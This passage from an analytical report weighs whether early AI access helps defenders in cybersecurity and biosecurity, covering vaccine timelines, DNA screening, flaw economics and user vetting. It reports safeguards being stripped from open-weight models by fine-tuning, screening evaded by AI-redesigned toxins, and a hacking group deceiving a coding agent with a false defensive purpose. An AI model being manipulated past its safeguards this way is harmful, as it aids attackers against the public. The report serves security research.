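Finally, companies that investigate break-ins would have to say which flaw each intruder had used. Confirmed break-ins usually come to light weeks or months later, says Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security company Dvuln, in Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild*. GLM-5.3 has been available to attackers only since the end of August, so a reliable count of what they did with it in the first few months may not exist until well into 2027.

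## Why a head start buys less against biological threats

A typical organisation takes about six weeks to install a software patch. Attackers move faster than that, but most defences against a new disease take much longer. Software makers can send users a fix over the internet, whereas protecting people from a new disease means designing a vaccine or drug, testing it in people, manufacturing it and delivering it to everyone at risk.

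AI can speed up some of these steps much more than others. It may help scientists design a vaccine sooner, but a volunteer's immune system still takes two or three weeks to respond fully. Testing also matters more than it does for software, because a company can replace a faulty patch the next day but doctors can't remove a vaccine from someone who has had it.

### From 326 days towards 100

Covid-19 gives the best recent measurement of how long it takes to develop and authorise a vaccine. *Delivering Pandemic Vaccines in 100 Days* (2022), by the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, covers the vaccines that strict regulators or the World Health Organization had authorised by October 2021. The first, from Pfizer-BioNTech, was authorised 326 days after the virus's genetic sequence became available on 11 January 2020. By then, at least 65 million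 cases and 1.6 million deaths had been recorded. The slowest vaccine took 706 days.

The vaccine developers had several advantages that they might not have next time. Scientists had already worked on two related viruses, SARS and MERS, and companies had spent years on mRNA and other methods that they could adapt quickly to a new virus. Some companies also began manufacturing before they knew whether their vaccines worked.

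CEPI estimates that developers could develop a vaccine in 250–300 days by combining the best practices from 2020. That assumes they have experience with a related virus and still finish large trials of whether the vaccine prevents disease.

CEPI's goal, which the G7 and G20 have endorsed, is to get a new vaccine approved within 100 days. Developers would spend about five weeks adapting a prototype vaccine they had already tested against a related virus, eight weeks testing the new version in people, and one week getting approval. They would need prototypes for many families of viruses, as well as trial networks and factories on standby. Regulators would have to authorise the vaccine for the people at highest risk once it produced an immune response, before anyone knew how well it prevented the disease. CEPI says developers should attempt this only with the right safeguards.

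The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat judged the goal "not yet achievable in many areas" in its *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026), published in January. Research funding had fallen again, and the United States had closed a programme for new vaccines and a group of centres looking for antiviral drugs. The systems for starting a rapid response also remained under-tested.

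### What a six-month lead would cover

Suppose defenders get a new biological capability six months before attackers. Six months is only an example, because the lags testers have measured for hacking don't apply to biology.

The table makes a generous assumption, which is that defenders know on the first day of their lead exactly which pathogen attackers will use.

| Vaccine timeline | Days to first authorisation | Compared with a lead of 182 days |
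|---|---|---|
| Slowest Covid-19 vaccine in CEPI's study | 706 | 524 days too late |
| Fastest Covid-19 vaccine | 326 | 144 days too late |
| Best practices from 2020 combined | 250–300 | 68–118 days too late |
| 100-day goal | 100 | 82 days to spare |

Only the 100-day plan fits, and an authorised vaccine protects people only after factories make the doses and health workers give them. Some people will also refuse them. Gavi's *COVAX world first vaccine sharing scheme saved millions* reports that the COVAX programme eventually delivered almost two billion Covid-19 doses to 146 countries, though more slowly than planned. Gavi, which helped to run the programme, cites an estimate that those doses saved 2.7 million lives. People in those countries who died waiting for a dose did not benefit from the vaccine's authorisation in a record 326 days.

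Defenders would not know which pathogen to prepare for. An AI that searches a browser's code for flaws gives the browser's maker a list of actual mistakes, which it can fix before anyone attacks. An AI that is good at biology might give vaccine developers a long list of possible threats, most of which nobody will ever make. The developers can't run a large trial to test whether a vaccine prevents a disease that nobody has. So the 326 days, or the 100, would probably start when doctors identified the first outbreak, which might be long after the lead had ended.

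Better AI during the outbreak would help, but mostly to design the vaccine. If AI eliminated the five weeks of adaptation in CEPI's plan, the plan would still take nine weeks. AI might also shorten the testing, since CEPI hopes that computer models will help predict whether a vaccine is toxic and which early signs show that it works. Those predictions wouldn't save much time unless regulators trusted them.

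Defenders could make better use of a head start by working on vaccines for whole families of viruses. A prototype would be useful whether the next outbreak came from a laboratory or a farm, and researchers could finish much of its testing in advance. But this work takes years, and it depends on the kind of research funding that has been falling. Giving vaccine companies early access to an AI model would speed up only part of it.

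### The weakness that defenders found first

A head start helped defenders in biology more when they had to fix software. Scientists can order the DNA for a particular gene from a synthesis company. Screening software compares each order with known toxins and pathogens and flags close matches for review. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* explains that companies also check who the customer is and whether the research purpose is plausible.

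In autumn 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, wondered whether AI could redesign a toxin so that screening software no longer recognised it. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* compares this to paraphrasing a sentence, which changes the words but keeps the meaning. Horvitz and his colleague Bruce Wittmann used open-source AI tools to generate variants on a computer. Working with two large DNA companies, they found that existing screening missed the variants.

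The researchers handled the weakness like a zero-day in software. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* says they worked confidentially for ten months with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and others to develop tests and patches. They published their results in *Science* in October 2025, after the patches were in wide use.

The full study covered about 76,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. Before the patches, screening tools flagged nearly all the original proteins but missed many of the variants. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues report in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* that the patched tools flagged an average of 97% of the variants that computer models rated more likely to still work, and missed about 3%. The team made none of these proteins in a laboratory, so nobody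 knows how many of the missed variants would have been harmful.

Later work is somewhat reassuring. Laboratory tests with harmless proteins suggest that current design tools may not be good enough to produce a protein that both works and evades the patched screening software. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) then gave four patched screening tools a harder test in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*. Two did well without further changes, and newer versions of the other two improved. But the tools look for resemblances to known threats, an approach the team expects to become less effective as AI design improves. Software that predicts what an unfamiliar protein does would be a better safeguard, but none is ready for use.

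The project is good evidence for fixing a weakness before publishing it, but weaker evidence for controlling who gets a capability first, because Microsoft had no early access to anything. The design tools were open-source, so an attacker could have used them on the same day, and an outsider could have found the weakness independently during those ten months. Defenders were ahead only because they thought of the problem first, or at least because nobody else is known to have exploited it. When the team discussed whom it could safely tell, it decided to include anyone who could repeat the experiment within a few hours, since they were already close enough to the problem.

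Ten months is also longer than the six-month lead in the example, even though this was a software fix and the companies wanted it. They might have worked faster with a deadline, and they probably had time to spare because so few people were trying to exploit the weakness. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, one of the DNA companies, told reporters that "close to zero" people have tried to produce malicious proteins. That makes the risk look smaller, but it also means there is no record of attacks that the patches stopped.

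Better screening makes a dangerous protein harder to buy, but only from companies that use it, and it does nothing for someone who has already been exposed to the protein.

### Why some of the data stayed restricted

The Microsoft team withheld some details even after the patches were in place, unlike most researchers who find a software flaw. The team's data and methods could still help someone look for the variants that screening misses.

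The team consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some wanted everything released so that other scientists could check and build on the work, while others wanted to limit what an attacker could learn. As a compromise, the team published the paper and left the sensitive material with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit.

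IBBIS divides the material into tiers, from low-risk summaries up to the software itself. Researchers requesting access must say who they are, where they work and what they plan to do. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise not to share the material. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to fund the scheme permanently. Another organisation can take over if IBBIS closes, and IBBIS can release material that is no longer dangerous. The data behind the 2026 follow-up are available only through the same process.

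This arrangement gives defenders a head start with no planned end date, which is possible because the restricted material is a set of files that one organisation holds. It would be much harder with a widely used AI model, or with a weakness that others could rediscover using free tools.

### Controlling biological models and data

Some researchers want similar controls on biological AI models, which learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that these models cannot refuse harmful-looking requests as a chatbot can, because they cannot detect what a user intends. The safeguards therefore have to come from outside the model. The review suggests controlling who can use it, screening its training data, monitoring its use, and putting separate limits on AI agents that can operate laboratory equipment.

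General chatbots' refusals meant to stop attackers also block legitimate work, a problem security teams already know. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether models refuse the right biology questions, recommends three levels of access. Everyone could use ordinary biological knowledge. Verified scientists with institutional oversight could also use some sensitive material, with restrictions on the most dangerous pathogens. Developers would remove the most hazardous material from training data, and models would refuse to discuss it with almost anyone.

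Trusted access for life scientists is well behind trusted access for security teams. In July 2026, *BioTIER* reported that neighbouring fields had systems for verifying users through their institutions, but that nobody had deployed such systems systematically for AI and biosecurity. Individual schemes such as IBBIS's exist, but no established system yet recognises a vaccine researcher across different AI services. Any such system would still have to tell real researchers from impostors.

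Other proposals would restrict the data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) suggests sorting biological data into Biosecurity Data Levels, with tighter controls at each higher level. Scientists would use the more hazardous data inside a trusted research environment, a secure computer system that lets them train and test models but checks anything they want to take out. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* also proposes limits, but only on a narrow set of pathogen data that pose particular risks with AI. If that set is small enough, most biologists would notice no difference.

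Leaving hazardous data out of a biological model may not keep the dangerous capability from people who can download the model. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, researchers have already used fine-tuning, a short period of extra training, to remove safeguards from open-weight models and recover hazardous information about pandemic agents.

Data controls can still be useful. Someone who wants to teach a model what its developer left out has to get the data from somewhere, so leaving data out works better if the data are also hard to obtain. Restrictions probably can't do much about sequences that have been public for years, because many people already have copies. They could do more to limit access to unreleased data.

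### What novices could do with a chatbot in a laboratory

Attackers also need time to turn access into results. A criminal who downloads a hacking model can use it the same day, but someone who asks a chatbot about viruses still has to do the laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI helps with that work.

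They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly divided them into two groups. One group could use the internet but not AI chatbots. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They got safety training and a list of goals, but no instructions for reaching them.

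Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be chance. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the group without AI, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

The researchers then combined the results from all five tasks, an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an uncertainty range from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62. People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps they tracked, so AI seems to have helped people get further even when they did not finish.

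The trial suggests that a lack of factual knowledge about biology is not the main obstacle for a beginner. Both groups said YouTube was the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe. By the end, people with AI thought it was less helpful than they had in the second week, while those without it had become more convinced that it would have helped them.

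Still, the result is limited in ways that matter for a judgement about risk:

- So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.
- The models date from mid-2025, and newer ones are much more capable.
- The tasks were separate and partly simplified, and the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials. Someone acting alone would have to arrange those too.
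- The participants were beginners. Trained biologists can spot a wrong answer and ask better questions, so AI may help them more.

Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. It can't show that today's models are safe to release or that they are dangerous.

If the modest effect held for current models, there would be less reason to worry about which beginners get a chatbot first, because few of them could do much with it. The order of access would matter more for people who already have the skills and equipment. They are a much smaller group, but if one of them succeeded, a vaccine would still take months to reach everyone.

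### Defences that work against an unknown disease

Some protection does not depend on knowing which pathogen is coming. An air filter removes particles from a room whichever virus they carry, better ventilation dilutes them, and a well-fitting respirator protects its wearer from them. An ordinary test finds only the disease it was designed for, but laboratories can also look for outbreaks by sequencing all the genetic material in sewage samples and investigating anything unfamiliar that is becoming more common.

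The main difficulty with a head start in biology is that defenders don't know what to prepare for. Filters and respirators avoid this problem because they will still work if attackers choose something that nobody predicted. A hospital can install filters and store respirators years before an outbreak, without access to a new AI model.

Slowing an outbreak can also help more than speeding up the vaccine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that doctors detect a new disease when ten people have it and that cases double every week. After 100 days, about 200,000 people will have caught it. If measures such as filters and respirators slow the spread so that cases double every two weeks, the total will be about 1,400 after 100 days and about 74,000 after 180 days. A vaccine that took 180 days would then arrive when fewer people had caught the disease than if the vaccine took 100 days and nothing slowed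 the spread.

The example ignores people becoming immune or changing their behaviour, and nobody knows whether these measures would halve the speed of a particular disease. Filters do little against diseases that spread through food, water or insect bites. Respirators work only if people have them and wear them properly. Cleaning the air in every school and office would be expensive and take years, so it too has a long conversion time, but governments and building owners can start before any dangerous capability exists.

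Early detection helps with both problems because people can start using respirators and isolating cases while the outbreak is small, and work on a vaccine can start sooner. But the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat found that outbreaks in 2025 had again exposed limited early detection. CEPI's 100-day plan relies on better surveillance, testing, contact tracing and social distancing to hold an outbreak back until the vaccine arrives.

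These general measures therefore probably matter more than first access for protecting people from a new disease. Early access has fewer uses, but some are valuable. DNA companies could use a new design model to find gaps in their screening before others have it. Public health laboratories could use it to improve surveillance, which *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* lists as a priority alongside privileged access to the most capable models. Vaccine developers could use it to improve their prototypes. The DNA companies have the strongest claim to go first, because they can change their defences with a software update.

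## Whether an early advantage grows or wears away

Once a software maker fixes a flaw, it is normally gone for good, but programmers keep writing new code with new flaws. How long a head start helps therefore depends on how many flaws are in the software people already use and how fast programmers add more.

### Old flaws and new ones

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's products contain 10,000 flaws. The company gets a new AI and uses it to remove 10% of the remaining flaws each month, while its programmers add 200. After one month 9,200 flaws remain, and after six months about 6,250. The decline slows as flaws get scarcer, and it stops at 2,000, because 10% of 2,000 is the 200 that the programmers add. In general,

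flaws in the long run = flaws added per month ÷ share removed per month

The starting number doesn't appear in this formula, so a company that began with 50,000 flaws would also end up with 2,000, though it would take longer.

| | After six months | After two years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% removed, 200 added | 6,250 | 2,640 | 2,000 |
| 10% removed, 400 added | 7,190 | 4,480 | 4,000 |
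| 20% removed, 200 added | 3,360 | 1,040 | 1,000 |
| 20% removed, 400 added | 4,100 | 2,040 | 2,000 |

The last row could describe a company that uses AI to fix flaws twice as fast and also to write twice as much code. It gets close to 2,000 much sooner than the company in the first row, but ends up no safer.

Now suppose that attackers get an equivalent AI after six months. By then, a company that had the AI from the start has about 3,750 fewer flaws than a similar company that gets it on the same day as the attackers and still has all 10,000. Two years later the difference is about 300. The first company was safer the whole time, and if attackers do most of their damage early on, its head start may have prevented a lot of harm. But the head start made almost no difference to the number of flaws in the long run, which depends on how fast the company removes flaws and how many it adds.

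The steady 10% is also optimistic, because it assumes that the company can fix every flaw the AI finds. Many of the open-source projects that Anthropic scanned had too few people to write patches, so they could fix only a limited number of flaws each month. If maintainers can fix 150 flaws a month and programmers add 200, the total grows by 50 a month no matter how many the AI finds.

### Whether flaws run out

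In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), the security researcher Eric Rescorla tested whether people were using up the supply of security flaws by finding them. If they were, reports of flaws in any one version of a program should become rarer as that version ages. He looked at four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0, and found no clear decline in reports for any of them. He also grouped flaws by the year programmers introduced them, from 1997 to 2000, and found a clear decline only for flaws from 1999.

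Rescorla then pooled all 1,391 flaws in his data, which he knew would exaggerate any decline. Even so, finding half of the flaws took about 2.5 years. That is about 2.3% a month, and at that rate the company in the example would end up with about 8,750 flaws instead of 2,000. Serious flaws didn't run out any faster than minor ones.

He concluded that publishing a flaw along with its patch might do more harm than good, because attackers exploit published flaws on machines that nobody has updated. On his reasoning, publication reduces the expected damage only if

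p × (private damage + public damage) > public damage

Here p is the chance that an attacker would otherwise find the same flaw. Private damage is the damage attackers do while only they know about the flaw, and public damage is the damage they do after it becomes public. Suppose, with invented numbers, that private damage would be $2 million and public damage $10 million. Publication then reduces expected damage only if p is above 83%. For a browser that updates itself overnight, public damage might be only $1 million, which would lower the threshold to 33%.

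Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, got a more encouraging result from better data. They followed OpenBSD for seven and a half years from May 1998 and traced each of 140 flaws back to the version that introduced it, finding that 87 were already there when the period began. People reported 58 of these old flaws in the first half of the period and 28 in the second (the trend analysis leaves one out). Using a statistical model, Ozment and Schechter estimated that people had found about two-thirds of the old flaws by the end.

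People were still slow to find the old flaws. Half of those they found took at least 2.6 years to turn up, in a system whose developers were unusually concerned with security. Much of the old code also stayed in use, with 61% of the lines in the final version unchanged since the first.

Neither study could measure how hard people were looking for flaws. Fewer reports might mean that fewer flaws remained, or that researchers had moved on to something more interesting. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that in the Mozilla project, which makes Firefox, the number of fixes rose and fell with the number of people making them. This is some reason to suspect that attention explains part of any decline in reports.

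In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox. The number of remaining flaws fell in both programs, though recent programmers did not necessarily write safer code than earlier ones. So the total can fall even if programmers keep making mistakes at the same rate, as long as people remove old flaws fast enough.

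Overall, the evidence suggests that flaws do run out in well-maintained software, but this takes years. A lead of five to seven months is short by comparison, at least at the speed people worked before AI.

### How often two parties find the same flaw

Fixing a flaw hinders attackers only if they would have found it themselves, so the benefit of a head start also depends on how often attackers find the same flaws as defenders.

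In 2017 the RAND Corporation studied a private collection of zero-days and estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of such flaws in a year. The figure for the first 90 days was below 1%, according to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, which also notes that the dataset was small and possibly unusual. The average flaw stayed secret for 6.9 years, though The Intercept (2017) reports that a quarter lasted less than 18 months and another quarter a decade or more. Some people in the trade disagreed with the average. Brown, of the security company Exodus, told Motherboard that in his experience a zero-day lasts about a year (*Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*).

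*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) measured how often two different parties reported the same flaw to a software maker. This happened with 12.7% of the more than 2,600 flaws in the data, ranging from 10.8% for Chrome to 21.9% for Android. An earlier version of the paper put the rate at 15 to 20%, but some of the matches it counted were automatic reports from Google's own testing system or repeat reports from one person.

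RAND compared one group's secret flaws with what later became public, while Herr and colleagues compared people who were all reporting flaws, often in the same popular products and for the same rewards. Neither study could detect attackers who found a flaw and kept quiet. As evidence about governments, Herr and colleagues mention that someone else had already discovered one of the five serious flaws in the NSA tools that the Shadow Brokers published, but five flaws are far too few to give a reliable rate.

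Rediscovery also tends to happen quickly or not at all. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of repeat reports came within a month of the first. Heartbleed, a flaw in software that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, went unnoticed for about two years. Then a Google researcher and a Finnish company found it independently within days of each other. Something, such as a new tool or a recent similar flaw, probably leads people to look in the same place at the same time.

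Overlap between searches can also show how many flaws are left. Biologists use a similar method to estimate the number of fish in a lake, by tagging some and seeing how many of the next catch have tags. If two teams independently find 100 flaws each, and 10 are the same, the program probably contains about 1,000 flaws (100 × 100 ÷ 10). If 50 are the same, the estimate falls to about 200. A high rate of rediscovery therefore means that a flaw is harder to keep secret and that removing all of them is more feasible.

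### Which of these findings survive AI

Rediscovery rates probably won't stay low. Human researchers have different habits and specialities, so they find different flaws, but two people who run similar models on the same code may well get similar lists. Project Zero and Anthropic already see more rediscovery, and the PHP flaw that three groups found within two weeks fits that pattern. OpenAI, as quoted on the forum Hacker News, said its scanning tool had independently found the weaknesses behind four of six flaws later fixed in dnsmasq, a small networking program. This is a developer's claim about only six flaws, but the rate is far above any that the 2017 studies measured.

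More rediscovery weakens Rescorla's objection to publishing flaws, because it makes p in his formula larger. It also makes the fish-counting method less reliable. If two AI tools find the same 50 flaws because both are good at spotting the same kind of mistake, the program could still contain thousands of another kind.

The decline in old flaws may not stay slow either, because its pace depended on how fast people could read code. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox after Mythos Preview had searched it. But AI can also find flaws that people missed for decades. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw dates from about the start of Ozment and Schechter's study, and nobody reported it during the years of auditing that followed. Their estimate that people had found two-thirds of the old flaws may have been right for the flaws people could find, but a better model can find more, and nobody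 knows how many more.

The finding that old code stays in use for a long time will probably remain true longer than the other findings, since companies have many reasons to leave working software alone. AI could speed up rewriting, but each rewrite can also introduce new mistakes.

The flow of new flaws is harder to predict, because AI now writes so much new code. If AI doubles the amount of new code, the number of flaws per line has to fall by half to keep the flow the same. The studies of OpenBSD and Firefox ended before programmers used AI much, so they don't show how AI will affect the flow.

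### What layers of defence do against many attackers

An organisation doesn't have to remove every flaw if it can stop an intruder who exploits one. In *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, Lohn (2025), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, models what happens when AI lets attackers make far more attempts, each different from the last.

In his simplest model, an attacker has to get past n defences, such as a firewall, a password and a limit on what each user can do. Each defence fails with probability p, and attackers make N independent attempts. The chance of at least one break-in is

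1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ

If an organisation has ten defences that each fail 43% of the time, an attacker who makes five attempts has about a 0.1% chance of getting past all of them. If attackers make five million attempts instead, the organisation needs about 17 more defences to keep the chance that low. Lohn finds this encouraging, because the number of attempts grows a millionfold while the number of defences less than triples. But a small hospital may struggle to run ten defences, let alone 27. The calculation also assumes that the defences fail independently, which they don't if one stolen administrator password opens several of them.

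Lohn also models defences that only slow an intruder down, which gives defenders time to notice and remove the intruder. The chance that an intruder gets past all n defences is e^(−λτn), where λ is how often defenders detect an intruder and τ is how long each defence delays one. The product λτ measures how fast detection is relative to attack. If AI makes both sides twice as fast, λτ stays the same, although attackers can fit more attempts into a year.

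A small change in relative speed matters much more than a large change in the number of attacks. With ten defences, 1,000 attempts and λτ equal to 1, the chance of at least one break-in is about 4%. If attackers become twice as fast and defenders do not, λτ falls to 0.5 and the chance rises to 99.9%. The organisation would need 20 defences to get back to 4%.

In practice, detection has to include responding to the intruder. When AI agents broke into the Dutch institute, responding took far longer than noticing them. Lohn points out that defenders can also slow attackers down, for example by requiring a person to approve risky actions or by locking accounts after failed logins. Attackers gain less from speed than they do in the model, because they often move slowly on purpose to avoid setting off alarms.

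Lohn's last model covers attackers who learn. Once such an attacker gets past a defence, they can get past it every time, so they don't have to beat every defence in a single run. If there are n defences and each attempt has a chance p of beating one, they need about n(1 − p)/p attempts in total. But every attempt gives defenders another chance to catch them. Lohn considers 15 defences that each take about 20 attempts to break, with a 5% chance of detection per attempt. Even with 100,000 attackers, the chance that any of them succeeds is below 5%. Doubling the detection rate cuts that chance to about one in 100 million, but halving the rate to 2.5% makes at least one break-in almost certain.

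This may be why Lohn sounded more worried later the same year. CSET's *Anthropic’s AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025) summarises an article in which he warned that layered defences could break down against large numbers of adaptive attackers. Both views fit his equations, in which a side gains the advantage by improving detection slightly more than the other side improves at avoiding it.

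The model leaves out that attackers can share what they learn, and that a defender who repairs a weakness after one attack also stops everyone else who was using it.

### What helps attackers more than defenders

In *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, Lohn and Jackson (2022) built separate models of phishing (messages that trick people into giving intruders access), the discovery of software flaws, and the race between patching and exploiting them. They changed each model's inputs to represent better technology. They found that people may overestimate AI's effect on phishing, though more of the attacks could go undetected. They also found that better tools for finding flaws could help attackers more than defenders.

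A simple calculation, separate from their model, shows that faster patching can matter more than faster exploits. Suppose half of all machines get a patch within 43 days, the median in Verizon's figures, and each unpatched machine is equally likely to get it on any given day. If attackers have an exploit seven days after the patch comes out, the average machine is open to attack for about 55 days. If AI lets them have it after one day, the average rises to 61 days. If defenders then halve the time they take to install patches, the average falls to 30 days.

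Attackers who become seven times faster gain only six days, while defenders who install patches twice as fast gain 31 days. Attackers were already fast enough that more speed adds little, but defenders still have a lot of time to save. If defenders used a head start to get faster at installing patches, that speed would help them against every later flaw as well as the ones they know about.

### How an advantage could grow

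A defender's advantage grows if early access changes the rates, and there are several ways in which it could.

The most lasting defense is to write code that can't contain certain mistakes. Shi and colleagues found that the OpenBSD and Firefox programmers tended to make similar errors, especially in managing memory. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most memory errors. Google has reported that these errors became a much smaller share of Android's flaws after it began writing more new code in such languages, even though it left most of the old code in place. Defenders don't need a head start to do this, but those with a capable model could also use the model to translate old programs, starting with the most exposed ones.

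Defenders can also reuse their tools. A company that has built a system to scan its code with AI can run it on every change before release, so that fewer new flaws reach customers. Google has long tested Chrome automatically for this reason. Records of past break-ins are also useful, because they show which defences failed and what an intruder looks like in the logs. A team that starts collecting these records six months early will probably still have more of them years later.

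In *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it*, Micah Steffenson of Idaho National Laboratory proposes a change that doesn't depend on finding flaws. He thinks Project Glasswing may gain time but "will not change the underlying dynamic". He wants operators of power grids and water systems to work out which failures would be catastrophic and redesign their equipment so that nobody can cause those failures through a computer. For example, a mechanical valve that opens when the pressure gets too high still works after an intruder has taken over the software. His laboratory has promoted this approach for more than a decade, so he isn't a neutral judge of it, but it is hard to see how a better AI model would get past a mechanical valve. Replacing equipment is slow and expensive, though, and Steffenson says operators have strong financial reasons to put it off.

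### How attackers wear it away

Attackers respond to better defences. They can look for another kind of flaw when one becomes scarce, or switch to an easier target.

Data from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, show signs of the first response. Schneier on Security's *Most of 2023’s Top Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Zero-Days* (2024) quotes the alliance's finding that more than half of the flaws attackers exploited most often in 2023 began as zero-days, up from less than half in 2022. Known flaws lose their value as people install patches, so attackers may have turned to unknown ones, though a change over one year could also have other causes.

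For the second response, attackers can choose from many targets that are slow to update. RAND, in a study of what it costs to maintain cyber weapons, found that minor updates arrive every 20 days on average for mobile phones and every 178 days for industrial control systems. Making phones safer may therefore push some attackers towards factories and power stations. Phone users would still benefit, but total harm would fall less than attacks on phones would.

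Attackers also learn directly from defenders' patches and firewall rules, so if defenders use AI to produce more patches, attackers have more to study.

But attackers also have to replace the cyber weapons they lose. RAND estimated that keeping at least five working for five years would cost about $125 million to $375 million, because updates keep closing the flaws they rely on. AI can raise that cost by helping defenders remove flaws faster, or lower it by making flaws and exploits cheaper to find.

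### Forecasts that attackers will gain first

Several researchers expect AI to help attackers first and defenders later. Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) reached this view in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, after surveying published research and reports of real attacks. They found that AI had so far influenced attack more than defence. Criminals were already using it on a large scale to deceive people, though most AI attacks on software had happened only in research. Defenders were using it to detect threats, but not yet much to sort through and fix flaws.

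They think a coordinated effort could eventually move the balance towards defenders, and they recommend giving defenders early access as one step. *AI in Cyber Conflict*, an essay for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, is more optimistic. It argues that AI makes attacks more efficient but not more effective, and that defence has more to gain from automation in the long term.

The events of 2026 fit the short-term part of these forecasts fairly well. Defenders found flaws much faster than they fixed them, and an attacker with AI agents broke into hundreds of PaperCut servers in three days. The long-term part is hard to test because neither forecast specifies when the long term begins. Guo and colleagues also wrote before Mythos Preview, when the best models they reviewed were much worse than human experts at exploiting flaws.

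A temporary advantage for attackers would be a reason to give defenders access early, when they would need it most. Early access wouldn't guarantee that defenders come out ahead later, because that depends on a coordinated effort that may not happen.

### Counting flaws over several generations of models

The best evidence would come from searching the same software repeatedly. Suppose testers leave a program unchanged except to repair the flaws each search finds, then let the next generation of models search it on the same budget. If three generations find 1,000, 300 and 90 serious flaws, the flaws are running out, and each search leaves fewer for an attacker with a better model. If they find 1,000, 900 and 950, each generation is finding many flaws that the previous one missed, and defenders need another head start whenever a new model appears. A fixed budget would also solve a problem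 in the studies by Rescorla and by Ozment and Schechter, which was that nobody knew how many hours people had spent reading code. Testers can record how much an AI search cost.

Testers would have to measure the flow of new flaws separately, by scanning new code every month and recording the number of lines added and the number of serious flaws per thousand lines. It would also help to track the age of the flaws that attackers exploit. If the age falls steadily, the old stock is probably running out, and security increasingly depends on how carefully people write new code. If attackers keep using flaws from ten or twenty years ago, defenders still have old flaws to fix.

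These counts should cover the software people are running as well as the latest version. A maker can remove nearly every flaw from its newest release while hospitals still use the 2019 version. If the number of exploitable flaws on running systems falls over several generations of models, the defenders' advantage is growing. If it falls after each period of early access and then rises again, the advantage is only temporary.

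## Whether defenders can be told apart from attackers

A developer can give defenders a head start only if it can recognise them. Since defenders and attackers often send the same requests, the developer also has to check who is sending them, and every check lets some attackers through or turns some defenders away.

### What a developer can check

An identity check compares a person with a passport or another official document. It makes it harder to apply under a false name or to apply again after a refusal, and it gives the police a lead if something goes wrong. It does not show what the person intends, and a criminal who has never been caught can pass it with a valid passport.

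A developer can also check who employs the applicant and who owns that employer. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies that are more than 50% owned by entities in China and other countries it considers adversarial, wherever the companies are based. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services* attributes the rule to the risk that a government could force such a company to share data or help its spies. The rule catches subsidiaries that an address check would miss, but it misses a company that is 49% owned by such entities, or an employee of an American bank who sells exploits on the side.

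Before a model attacks a system, the developer can ask the user to prove that they own the system, for example by placing a particular file on their website. An intruder who already controls the website could place the file too. Attackers can also practise on their own copy of a program. The PaperCut attacker built a practice network before breaking into anyone else's, and would have passed an ownership check on it. Many honest researchers would fail such a check because they look for flaws in software that other people own.

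A stated purpose is the easiest thing to fake. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign against about 30 organisations and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the group told Anthropic's coding agent it was doing defensive security testing, then had the agent do an estimated 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. The hacker in Addis Ababa told the same lie. Asking for a purpose is still somewhat useful because the developer can compare the answer with what the user does later.

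Monitoring behaviour is the only one of these checks that continues after the user gets access. If a tester with permission to attack one company's network starts scanning 300 others, the developer can close the account. But by then the tester may have done some damage, and monitoring can't detect someone who gets an exploit for a permitted test and uses it somewhere else.

Monitoring also conflicts with customers' wish for privacy. Anthropic required Fable 5 customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could study attempts to get round the safeguards. It admitted in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that this had "real costs" with customers. By September the company had a system that monitors automatically without keeping any data, according to *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*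 (Kovacs, 2026).

### Small error rates and large numbers of applicants

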